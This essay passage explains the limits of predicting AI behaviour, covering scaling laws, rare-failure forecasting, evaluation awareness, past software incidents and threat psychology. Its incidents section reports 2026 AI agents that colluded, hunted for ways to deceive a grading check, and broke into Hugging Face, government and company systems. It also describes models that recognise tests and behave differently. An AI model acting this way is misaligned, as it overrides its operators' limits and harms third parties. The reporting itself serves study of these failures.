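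The usual formula for the average loss is E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ, where p is the number of weights, d is the amount of training data, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. Developers estimate the constants from small models and then calculate the loss of a large one. In an invented example, the removable part of the loss is 1.00 for a small model, 0.80 with ten times as much computing power, and 0.64 with a hundred times as much. Each tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.8, so the next should bring it to about 0.51.

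Developers may be able to forecast a model's loss well and still be unable to forecast what the model can do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues gave the example of three-digit addition in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to forecasting the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than the weather on one day.

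They also pointed out that people can ask a language model anything, so its makers may not know about an ability until somebody happens to try it. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that they could get it to discuss any subject.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extending the results of smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the apparent jumps in ability might be a "mirage" created by how researchers score answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that scores counting only perfect answers can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

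Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer, and it has the same chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

Someone who scored each digit of the sum separately would see steady progress and could have predicted the later improvement, while someone who scored only whole answers would see almost no progress and then a leap. But the leap is real for a person who needs the sum, because they can't use an answer that has nine correct digits and is still wrong.

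Some jumps remain even with smoother scores. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add long numbers, starting hundreds of times from different random weights. At many sizes, the models split into two groups according to whether they could add numbers longer than those in training. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could by chance see a sudden jump. The models still fell into two groups when the researchers used a smooth score. The researchers found a similar split among 80 copies of a language model with half a billion weights, after replacing part of each copy with random numbers and retraining it.

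Nobody trains the largest models hundreds of times, so it is uncertain how much luck matters for them. If luck does matter, forecasters can at best give the probability that a training run will produce some abilities.

Abilities also depart from simple trends in ways other than jumps. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39 per cent). On the others it jumped, rose and fell, got worse as the loss improved, or followed no clear trend. Performance on one set of common-sense questions followed an irregular curve in one project and a clean one in another, which had set up the test differently.

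Some of the difficulty came from poor experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, showed that the loss follows the usual formula even in models with only 4 million weights, if researchers choose the training settings carefully. They found no pattern when they tried 4 combinations of settings for each model size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. They still warn that small errors grow when researchers extend the curve to much larger models, and that performance on particular tasks remains irregular.

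After the stage that the formula describes, developers train a model further, for example on people's preferences between answers. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training can change performance a great deal even when the computing power used for the first stage stays the same. A developer in 2026 can therefore forecast a well-tuned model's loss and its performance on some familiar tasks, but not everything the finished product will be able to do.

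### What users expect

Users usually judge a model by the answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 tasks.

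People's generalisations were sensible by human standards. A wrong answer about chemistry made them doubt the model's knowledge of metabolism, while a right answer about a television comedy did not affect their view of its arithmetic. But such generalisations may not hold for a model. Meta's Llama-2 correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after several players had swapped places. This made participants more confident that it would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

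Vafa and colleagues then trained a small program to imitate these judgements and used it to compare eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best. But GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, for a cautious user who would rely on a model only if at least 99 per cent sure of the answer. This score is close to the average probability of failure that people gave to questions the model then got wrong, so they gave GPT-4 roughly a 60 per cent chance of success on those questions.

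Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can create false confidence. The evidence for a difference between models is weak, since the best of the eight models scored only 0.392 and the comparison used 500 pairs of questions. The evidence does suggest that people were no better at predicting GPT-4's errors than those of much less capable models. Participants did not know which model they were judging and saw only one answer before changing their estimate, so regular users of a particular model might do better.

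*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature* the same year by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, examined whether models make errors where people expect them. Questions that people consider easy were also easier for the models, but at every level of difficulty the models made errors that people sometimes missed. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, the researcher Andreas Kaltenbrunner noted that the larger models tended to give plausible wrong answers where they might have avoided the question. This removes a warning sign that users could have relied on.

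Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies, so the error rates are out of date. The *Nature* paper's researchers later published dozens of examples of the same problems in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the problems persisted in these models, but not how common they were. Errors may become harder to catch as they become rarer, because a user who has seen a hundred good answers has less reason to check the next one.

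### Predicting single answers

A program can predict a model's errors from the demands of each question. An average score, such as DeepSeek-R1's 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition, gives little indication of which problems the model will get wrong. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated the demands of each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. A rating of 0 means that the question does not require the ability, and 5 or more means that it requires a great deal of it.

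They also estimated, for each scale, the level at which a model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's ratings are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question requires level 4 on the second scale and the model reaches only 2. Its level of 4 on the third scale does not make up for this.

Zhou and colleagues used a language model to rate 16,108 questions, and trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models. A predictor's accuracy here is the chance that it gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5. The figures below average this accuracy across the language models, with more weight on the more accurate models.

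| Questions used to test the predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of its training | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of its training | 0.75 |

On familiar tasks, the predicted probabilities also differed from the actual success rates by about one percentage point on average. If the predictor gave a large group of questions a 70 per cent chance of success, the model got about 70 per cent of them right.

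More capable models were not harder to predict. GPT-3.5 got 41 per cent of the questions right and o1 got 84 per cent, but the predictor was slightly more accurate for o1 on familiar tasks. GPT-4o was the most predictable model. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the predictor's accuracy fell most for models trained to reason at length, such as o1. The questions were short and had answers the researchers could mark right or wrong, so the results do not show whether anyone could predict an agent's behaviour over hours of work.

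### What a clean test proves

For a serious failure, such as giving a stranger instructions for making a weapon, testers need to know about rates far below one per cent. Suppose they run a model 10,000 times and see no failures. If the true failure rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when r is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. The chance is smaller at higher rates, so the testers can rule those out with 95 per cent confidence.

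If testers run 10,000 trials without a failure, they still cannot rule out a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test does not show that. In general, the highest failure rate they cannot rule out is about 3 divided by the number of trials without a failure. To bring it down to one in a billion, they would need 3 billion trials without a failure.

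This calculation assumes that the test requests are a random sample of everything people will ask the model. Suppose 1 per cent of real requests are in a language that the testers left out, and the model fails on half of those. It would fail 5 million times in a billion uses, and no number of tests in the other languages would reveal it. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers wrote 100 requests and reworded each of them 100 times, they may have learned little more than they would from 100 trials.

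### Forecasting rare failures

When a model passes a test, testers can learn more by measuring how close it came to failing. A language model calculates a probability for each piece of text it might produce, so researchers with access to those probabilities can work out how likely it was to give a particular harmful answer, even if it never did. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to predict failures across far more requests than they had tested.

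Their method looks at the most dangerous requests in a test. If p is the probability that a request produces the harmful answer, −ln p gets smaller as the request gets more dangerous. Jones and colleagues found that for the worst requests, −ln p tends to fall by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In this invented example it halves:

| Number of requests | −ln p for the worst request | p |
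|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 1.25 | 29% |

A tester with 1,000 requests can measure the first two rows, since the tenth-worst request is about as dangerous as the worst in a typical hundred. The last two rows are forecasts: even if the model refused all 1,000 requests, the tester can predict that someone who sends 100,000 will probably find one that works on nearly a third of attempts.

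Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A forecast of 1 in 1,000 would count as correct if the true value was anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Forecasts this accurate can separate a remote danger from a likely one, but can't guarantee that a rate will stay under a strict limit. Across all their settings, 72 per cent of the forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten, and 34 per cent were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

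The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the test, while companies' models handle billions a day. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and the later requests from the same source. They did not test attackers who change tactics after each refusal, as someone attacking a real model will.

### Models that can recognise a test

A test may also be a poor guide to real use because the model can tell the two apart, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, measured this by how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. In September 2025, they reported that the rate had risen from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run.

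Later figures are higher. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported an increase from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies use different tests, so these percentages do not form a single trend. They may also understate how often models recognise tests, since a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

Li and colleagues measured more directly how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave 12 models 746 records, some of each kind, and asked which was which. Given one record of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 lowest and Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model in each company's family did best.

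The models were asked directly, so these results don't show how often they consider whether they are being tested when no one prompts them. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from a company's own traffic. All the models also tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, so the source of the records affected the results. But some evidence suggests that recognising a test affects how models behave. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with this recognition, and the models' behaviour on safety tests changed.

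A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might behave worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Suppose a model fails once in every 1,000 real uses but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises 90 per cent of tests. Only 1,000 of 10,000 trials could then reveal a failure, and there is a 37 per cent chance that none would. In that case, the testers would conclude that the failure rate was at most 3 in 10,000 when it was 10 in 10,000. If the model recognised every test, running more tests would not reveal the failures.

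Testers can reduce the problem by using real requests. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking past conversations, removing the last answer and having a new model write a replacement. This works better for chatbots than for agents, because an agent's actions change what happens next, and testers cannot safely let an agent repeat a real payment or attack.

### Which predictions are reliable

Predictions are now fairly reliable for averages over many cases of a familiar kind. Suppose a company uses a model to sort 10,000 customer complaints, and a predictor like the one Zhou and colleagues built gives each a 95 per cent chance of being sorted correctly. If the complaints resemble the questions used to train the predictor, the company can expect roughly 400 to 600 mistakes and hire enough people to deal with them. But even with the predictor, the company cannot know for certain which complaints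 the model will get wrong.

If the same company lets an agent spend its money, an average is not enough, because one bad payment could cost more than all the good ones save. The company would need to know how the agent will behave in situations the tests did not include, when somebody tries to trick it, or when it has learned to tell tests from real work. No current method predicts any of these reliably. The company can use forecasts of rare failures to estimate whether the risk is closer to one in a thousand or one in a million, as long as the kinds of requests stay the same.

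## Recorded incidents, from pricing programs to AI agents

Programs surprised their owners long before anyone gave an AI agent money to spend. Some of the most expensive surprises came from software that people had written line by line, so machine learning cannot fully explain why software behaves unexpectedly. Comparing those cases with the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 helps show which failures better programming would have prevented.

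### A textbook for $23.7 million

In 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper for $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 shipping. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how Eisen watched the prices until he could work out the rule behind each.

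Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore raised the price by about 26.8 per cent (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684). If bordeebook's price started at $100, it would be 100 × 1.2684ⁿ dollars after n rounds, passing $1,000 in the tenth round and $1 million in the 39th. It would reach its peak of $23,698,655.93 after about 52 rounds, which is less than two months at one round a day.

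Each rule makes sense on its own, so a programmer who checked only one would have found nothing wrong with it. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone placed an order, so it needed a higher price to cover the cost. Together, two such rules raise prices without limit if the product of their multipliers is greater than 1, and push prices towards zero if it is less than 1. Sellers can set such rules with third-party software, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012), so they need not be programmers.

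The spiral ended when somebody noticed. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. The second price was again 1.27059 times the first, so bordeebook was evidently still using its rule.

Better programming would easily have prevented this. Eisen pointed out that neither program had a "sanity check" on its prices. If bordeebook's program had required a person's approval for any price above $1,000, the spiral would have stopped in the tenth round. The seller would not have needed to predict what profnath's program would do, or even to know that it existed.

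### Old code at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a fault in the trading software of Knight Capital, an American broker, led to a loss of more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the agency's case, explains how it happened.

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg, if turned on, would keep trading after it had filled an order.

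In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. On 1 August the eighth server, still running the old code, received orders with the setting switched on and began trading without stopping. In about 45 minutes, Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

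Nothing in the software stopped this. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Staff saw the shares piling up but could not quickly tell where they came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

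A program that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones could have caught the fault and halted trading. But the SEC also concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the loss, and such a check has little to do with how well anyone writes code. Proving mathematically that the new code was correct would not have helped, because the eighth server was not running that code. Less than a year earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data, and had responded with changes aimed only at that problem. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

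### Microsoft's Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to hold playful conversations with young Americans on Twitter. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and some of them deliberately taught it to be abusive. Within a day it was posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised and wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

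Programmers wrote the instructions that caused Knight's losses, but Microsoft's programmers did not write Tay's offensive posts. People at Microsoft did decide to let strangers influence what Tay learned and to publish its posts without anyone reading them first. A filter could have blocked a list of slurs but not every offensive post, because someone can deny the Holocaust in polite words, and nobody has a complete specification of what is offensive.

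Johnson and Verdicchio pointed out that Tay nevertheless stayed within its limits, since it never learned to do anything except post. It harmed the people it insulted and Microsoft's reputation, and the company could stop the harm by switching off one account.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden string of characters from its target program by using one particular flaw, and OpenAI told the agents that no other method would count. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, with no access to the internet.

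Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, examined records of about 1,300 agents for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained access to limited internal data and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its own customers' data.

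Many of the agents had tasks with no solution. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way, which they had not intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

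Within hours, agents found a way to work out the hidden string without exploiting the target. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would check how they had obtained the string. They spent days looking for ways to deceive a check that OpenAI had never installed, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who knew OpenAI's real scoring rule perfectly would not have predicted the attack from it, because the attack could not raise an agent's score.

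Accounts of the agents' motive differ slightly. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI describes looking up solutions as a main cause. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents were looking for information about the scoring more than for answers. OpenAI adds that some agents drifted from their own tasks and gathered whatever access might be useful to the group. None of this evidence suggests that the agents were trying to harm Hugging Face, and one of the company's employees told Fortune that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things".

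Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it, though many had noted that it was outside their task. One agent stopped because the action it was considering was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent told it to. A few refused and left.

OpenAI identified four patterns behind the behaviour: reward hacking, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. It found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had reinforced it. Better instructions alone would probably not have prevented this, because the agents already had clear ones. OpenAI had also isolated the agents, but the conventional software it used to do so had flaws that nobody knew about.

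People made several of the decisions that let the attack happen. OpenAI had left off the instructions, filters and monitoring it applies to its public products, to measure what the models could do. In late May, a team at the company saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June, security staff investigated unusual activity and advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents caused an outage on 4 July, but the managers who dealt with it did not understand the significance of the message board, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

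OpenAI estimates that its usual product settings can make attacks on infrastructure during this test more than 100 times rarer, and says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. These estimates are plausible but may be generous, since OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not check either claim. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the origins of the behaviour in training. They spent six days at the company and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the records. They warn that Sol made mistakes and may have described other agents too charitably.

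### Three organisations and a wrong belief

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, a model had entered a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April, three months before anyone noticed. Anthropic had reached two victims by the time it published the report, and neither had detected the intrusion.

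In each run, the model had to find a string hidden in a simulated network. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the simulation. The instructions also did not say where the models could look.

| Model | Runs | What happened | What the model did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
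| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Reached a database with several hundred rows of data at a company whose name matched the fictional target's | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Released harmful software that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security company's systems | Decided that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company | Stopped |

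Mythos 5 noted early in its run that releasing the software would be wrong if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was not real, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had set up a fake environment.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. This fairly describes how they began, since correct network settings would have prevented all six. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because in all four of its runs the model recognised that the company it was attacking was real and kept attacking. Anthropic also thinks a list of permitted systems would probably have kept the models off the internet. The UK AI Security Institute's tests give some reason to doubt this, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside such a list. The newest of Anthropic's three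 models behaved best, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three models in three different situations.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system while working on a research task about public spending on health that OpenAI had given it, not a security test. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's review found no access to patients' records, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* (Computertrends).

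Reports differ on what the agent accessed. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says it accessed three government websites, while Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* says it accessed the agency that runs the portal plus three other systems. Little is public about the agent's reasoning, so it is hard to say whether it misunderstood what it was allowed to read or knew it was not allowed to and carried on.

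According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was running without OpenAI's usual safeguards, like the agents in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and emailed the agency on 10 September. Antena 3 reports that staff checked the mailbox only once a day. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary committee that the company should have informed those affected much sooner.

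Better programming of the government's portal might have been enough to keep the agent from getting the files in this case, since OpenAI told the agency by email that the portal had a security flaw. But other websites have flaws too, and people who give an agent an ordinary research task are unlikely to think of telling it not to break into websites.

### Wider bounds and a search for gaps

Tay could only post messages, but the agents of 2026 could run programs and reach the internet. They still met obstacles. Mythos 5, for example, tried to pay for a service it thought it needed, could not get the money, and found another way.

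This persistence makes human mistakes more dangerous. Knight's technician made one error, and the eighth server repeated the same useless trades without looking for other errors to exploit. An agent with a goal may try one possibility after another until it finds a gap, so a precaution that is good enough against accidents may be useless against it. Suppose each computer on a network has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a basic weakness, independently of the others. A program that contacts one computer at random will almost never find a weak one. A program that tries 9,000 will find nine on average, and the chance that it finds none is 0.999⁹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 8,000.

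Johnson and Verdicchio could still trace every one of these cases to human decisions. People left the internet connected, switched off safeguards and restarted tests after a warning. Those decisions explain why the agents could reach strangers' systems, but they do not fully explain why an agent that had recognised a real target kept attacking it, or why one with a research task entered a private part of a government portal. The agents' training also helps explain that behaviour. Unlike bordeebook, the agents' developers had no line of code to correct, so they could only retrain the models or put better barriers around them.

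### What case reports leave out

Surprising events are more likely to be reported. If the two booksellers had checked their prices once a week, a spiral that began at $100 would have reached only about $530 before somebody noticed, and nobody would have written about it. Eisen doubted that his laboratory had found the only example. Nobody knows how many pricing rules were running on Amazon in 2011, or how many of them worked as their owners wished, so the case shows that such a spiral can happen but not how often.

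Anthropic's review is unusual because it includes the number of uneventful runs. Six out of 141,006 runs is about 1 in 23,500, far below the 8 per cent in the UK AI Security Institute's July runs. The difference is weak evidence about which models are safer, because the institute's runs all involved one hard challenge, while Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, including many where it may never have had a reason to look for it.

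The right total is harder to choose for the attack on Hugging Face. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, but more than half of those that used the message board. The agents also read one another's messages and often followed one another's instructions, so the 700 cases are not independent evidence. If the agent that started the message board had not done so, hundreds of agents might have behaved differently.

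Published cases also omit incidents that nobody has found or chosen to report. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but the other victims in the Anthropic and OpenAI cases learned of the intrusions from those companies weeks or months later. Computertrends notes that AI companies still decide whether to disclose such intrusions. In November 2026, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare case, including a new regulator and compulsory reporting of harm caused by AI. Compulsory reporting would give a better count of incidents, but calculating a rate would also require companies to publish how many runs they had searched and how thoroughly, as Anthropic partly did.

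## Experiments on why unpredictability causes fear

The incidents of 2026 give people some reason to fear AI agents. Johnson and Verdicchio had a different fear in mind, one that comes from misunderstanding what engineers mean when they call a machine autonomous. Their explanation has four links:

1. People who hear that a machine is autonomous think it has something like free will.
2. Because they think it has free will, they conclude that programming cannot control it.
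3. Because they think programming cannot control it, they expect it to behave unpredictably.
4. Because they expect unpredictable behaviour, they are afraid.

Psychologists have done many experiments on whether unpredictability causes fear, though mostly with electric shocks rather than machines. A few experiments bear on whether autonomy makes a machine seem more like a person. Researchers have studied the two links about programming much less. In the closest experiment, they told participants that a robot could disobey, so participants didn't have to infer it.

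### Predictable and unpredictable shocks

Researchers often study threat by having people wait for mild electric shocks under three conditions. In all of them, a coloured shape appears on a screen from time to time. In the neutral condition there are no shocks. In the predictable condition a shock can come only while the shape is showing. In the unpredictable condition a shock can come at any moment, whether or not the shape is showing. Participants always know which condition they are in, because written instructions stay on the screen.

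*Major Depression Is Not Associated with Blunting of Aversive Responses* describes a version in which each condition lasts 150 seconds and the shape appears four times, for eight seconds each time. In the predictable condition, participants have 32 seconds in which a shock might come and 118 in which they can relax. In the unpredictable condition, they can never relax, even if they receive no more shocks than in the predictable one.

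To measure the effect without relying on self-reports, researchers play sudden noises and record how strongly participants blink, since people startle more when they expect harm. According to *Don’t worry, it won’t be fine*, earlier studies usually found a stronger startle under predictable threat than in the neutral condition, and the strongest under unpredictable threat. If the reason is that people can also use a warning signal to tell when they are safe, the shape should matter more in some conditions than in others. *The relationship between dlPFC activity during unpredictable threat and CO2-induced panic symptoms*, a study of 63 people, found this for both startle and ratings of anxiety.

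Psychologists who use this test distinguish fear from anxiety. *Increased Anxiety After Stimulation of the Right Inferior Parietal Lobe* explains that a predictable shock produces brief fear, while the threat of an unpredictable one produces longer-lasting anxiety. In these terms, unpredictability mainly causes anxiety. Johnson and Verdicchio don't make this distinction and use "AI anxiety" to mean fear of AI that is out of control.

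The shock experiments show that a threat is worse when people cannot tell when it will come. They do not show that unpredictability is frightening on its own, because the participants knew a shock was possible. People are not afraid of a shuffled playlist, for example, even though they cannot predict the next song.

### Stress and the chance of harm

Most of these experiments compare complete predictability with complete unpredictability. *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (De Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) tested degrees of unpredictability in between. In each of 320 rounds, 45 participants saw one of two rocks on a screen and guessed whether there was a snake under it. Whenever there was, they received a painful shock to the left hand. The chance of a snake changed every 26 to 38 rounds without warning, so participants had to keep learning. A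 correct guess earned five pence but did not prevent the shock.

Participants rated their stress 65 times during the task. The researchers also recorded skin conductance, which rises with sweating, in 37 of them and pupil size in 22. They measured the stress hormone cortisol in the saliva of 20, but cortisol changes too slowly to match to single rounds, so it only confirmed that the task was stressful. The researchers used each person's guesses to estimate how likely that person thought a shock was at any moment.

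If the believed chance is p, the uncertainty about the next round is p × (1 − p):

| Believed chance of a shock | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 |

Stress ratings, pupil size and skin conductance all rose and fell with people's uncertainty about whether they would get a shock. After allowing for the number of recent shocks, people were more stressed when they thought there was an even chance of a shock than when they were nearly sure of one. Their own estimate of the uncertainty predicted their stress better than the true uncertainty did. This fits the earlier finding by Schuff and colleagues that a program can become less predictable without feeling less predictable to its users.

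De Berker and colleagues compared this explanation with three others: surprise at recent outcomes, uncertainty about the probability, and uncertainty about how fast it was changing. Uncertainty about the next outcome was the best explanation overall, but they estimated that it was best for only 41 per cent of people, so the others may matter too. Users of a learned system face all of these kinds of uncertainty at once, because they do not know how often it fails or whether the next version will fail more.

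The result is hard to apply to fears about AI, because people usually think of the harm as unlikely. Suppose someone raises their estimate of the chance that an AI agent will empty their bank account from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. The danger doubles, and the uncertainty nearly doubles, from 0.0099 to 0.0196. If the person becomes more anxious, nobody can tell which change caused it. The snake experiment could separate the two because the chance of a shock was often above one half, where more danger means less uncertainty.

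Participants whose stress followed the uncertainty more closely also guessed better. This is only a correlation, but de Berker and colleagues suggest that such stress may help people learn about a threat. If so, anxiety about an unpredictable machine may lead people to watch it more carefully, and need not come from confusion.

People also differ in how much uncertainty they can tolerate. *Transdiagnostic physiological correlates of unpredictable threat anticipation* notes that people with anxiety-related disorders consistently report more difficulty tolerating it. The same machine may therefore alarm one user but not another, even if neither misunderstands how it works.

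### Unpredictable gadgets and minds

Johnson and Verdicchio think people first credit a machine with free will and therefore expect it to behave unpredictably. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, found evidence that people instead see unpredictable behaviour first and then credit the machine with a mind.

In one experiment, 32 people read descriptions of 30 gadgets. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. In the predictable version, the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. In the unpredictable version, Clocky did one or the other, and the owner couldn't choose which. Each participant read the unpredictable version for half the gadgets and the predictable version for the rest. They then rated how much each gadget seemed to have a mind of its own, emotions, and "intentions,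 free will, consciousness". On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 2.02 for unpredictable gadgets and 1.69 for predictable ones.

In another experiment, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum asked a robot on a computer screen ten yes-or-no questions. The answers were random, but some visitors got five "yes" and five "no", while others got eight of one and two of the other. Visitors who got the even mixture gave the robot an average of 1.87 out of 5 for having a mind, compared with 1.57 among those who got mostly "yes" and 1.26 among those who got mostly "no". The difference between the even mixture and mostly "yes" was small enough to be due to chance.

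The effect appears in several experiments, but the ratings are close to the bottom of the scale. Most participants did not believe that an alarm clock had free will, although the instructions asked them to take the questions literally. The gadget descriptions also changed predictability and control together, since the owner of a programmable clock both knows and decides what it will do. People may credit a machine with a mind as much because they cannot control it as because they cannot predict it.

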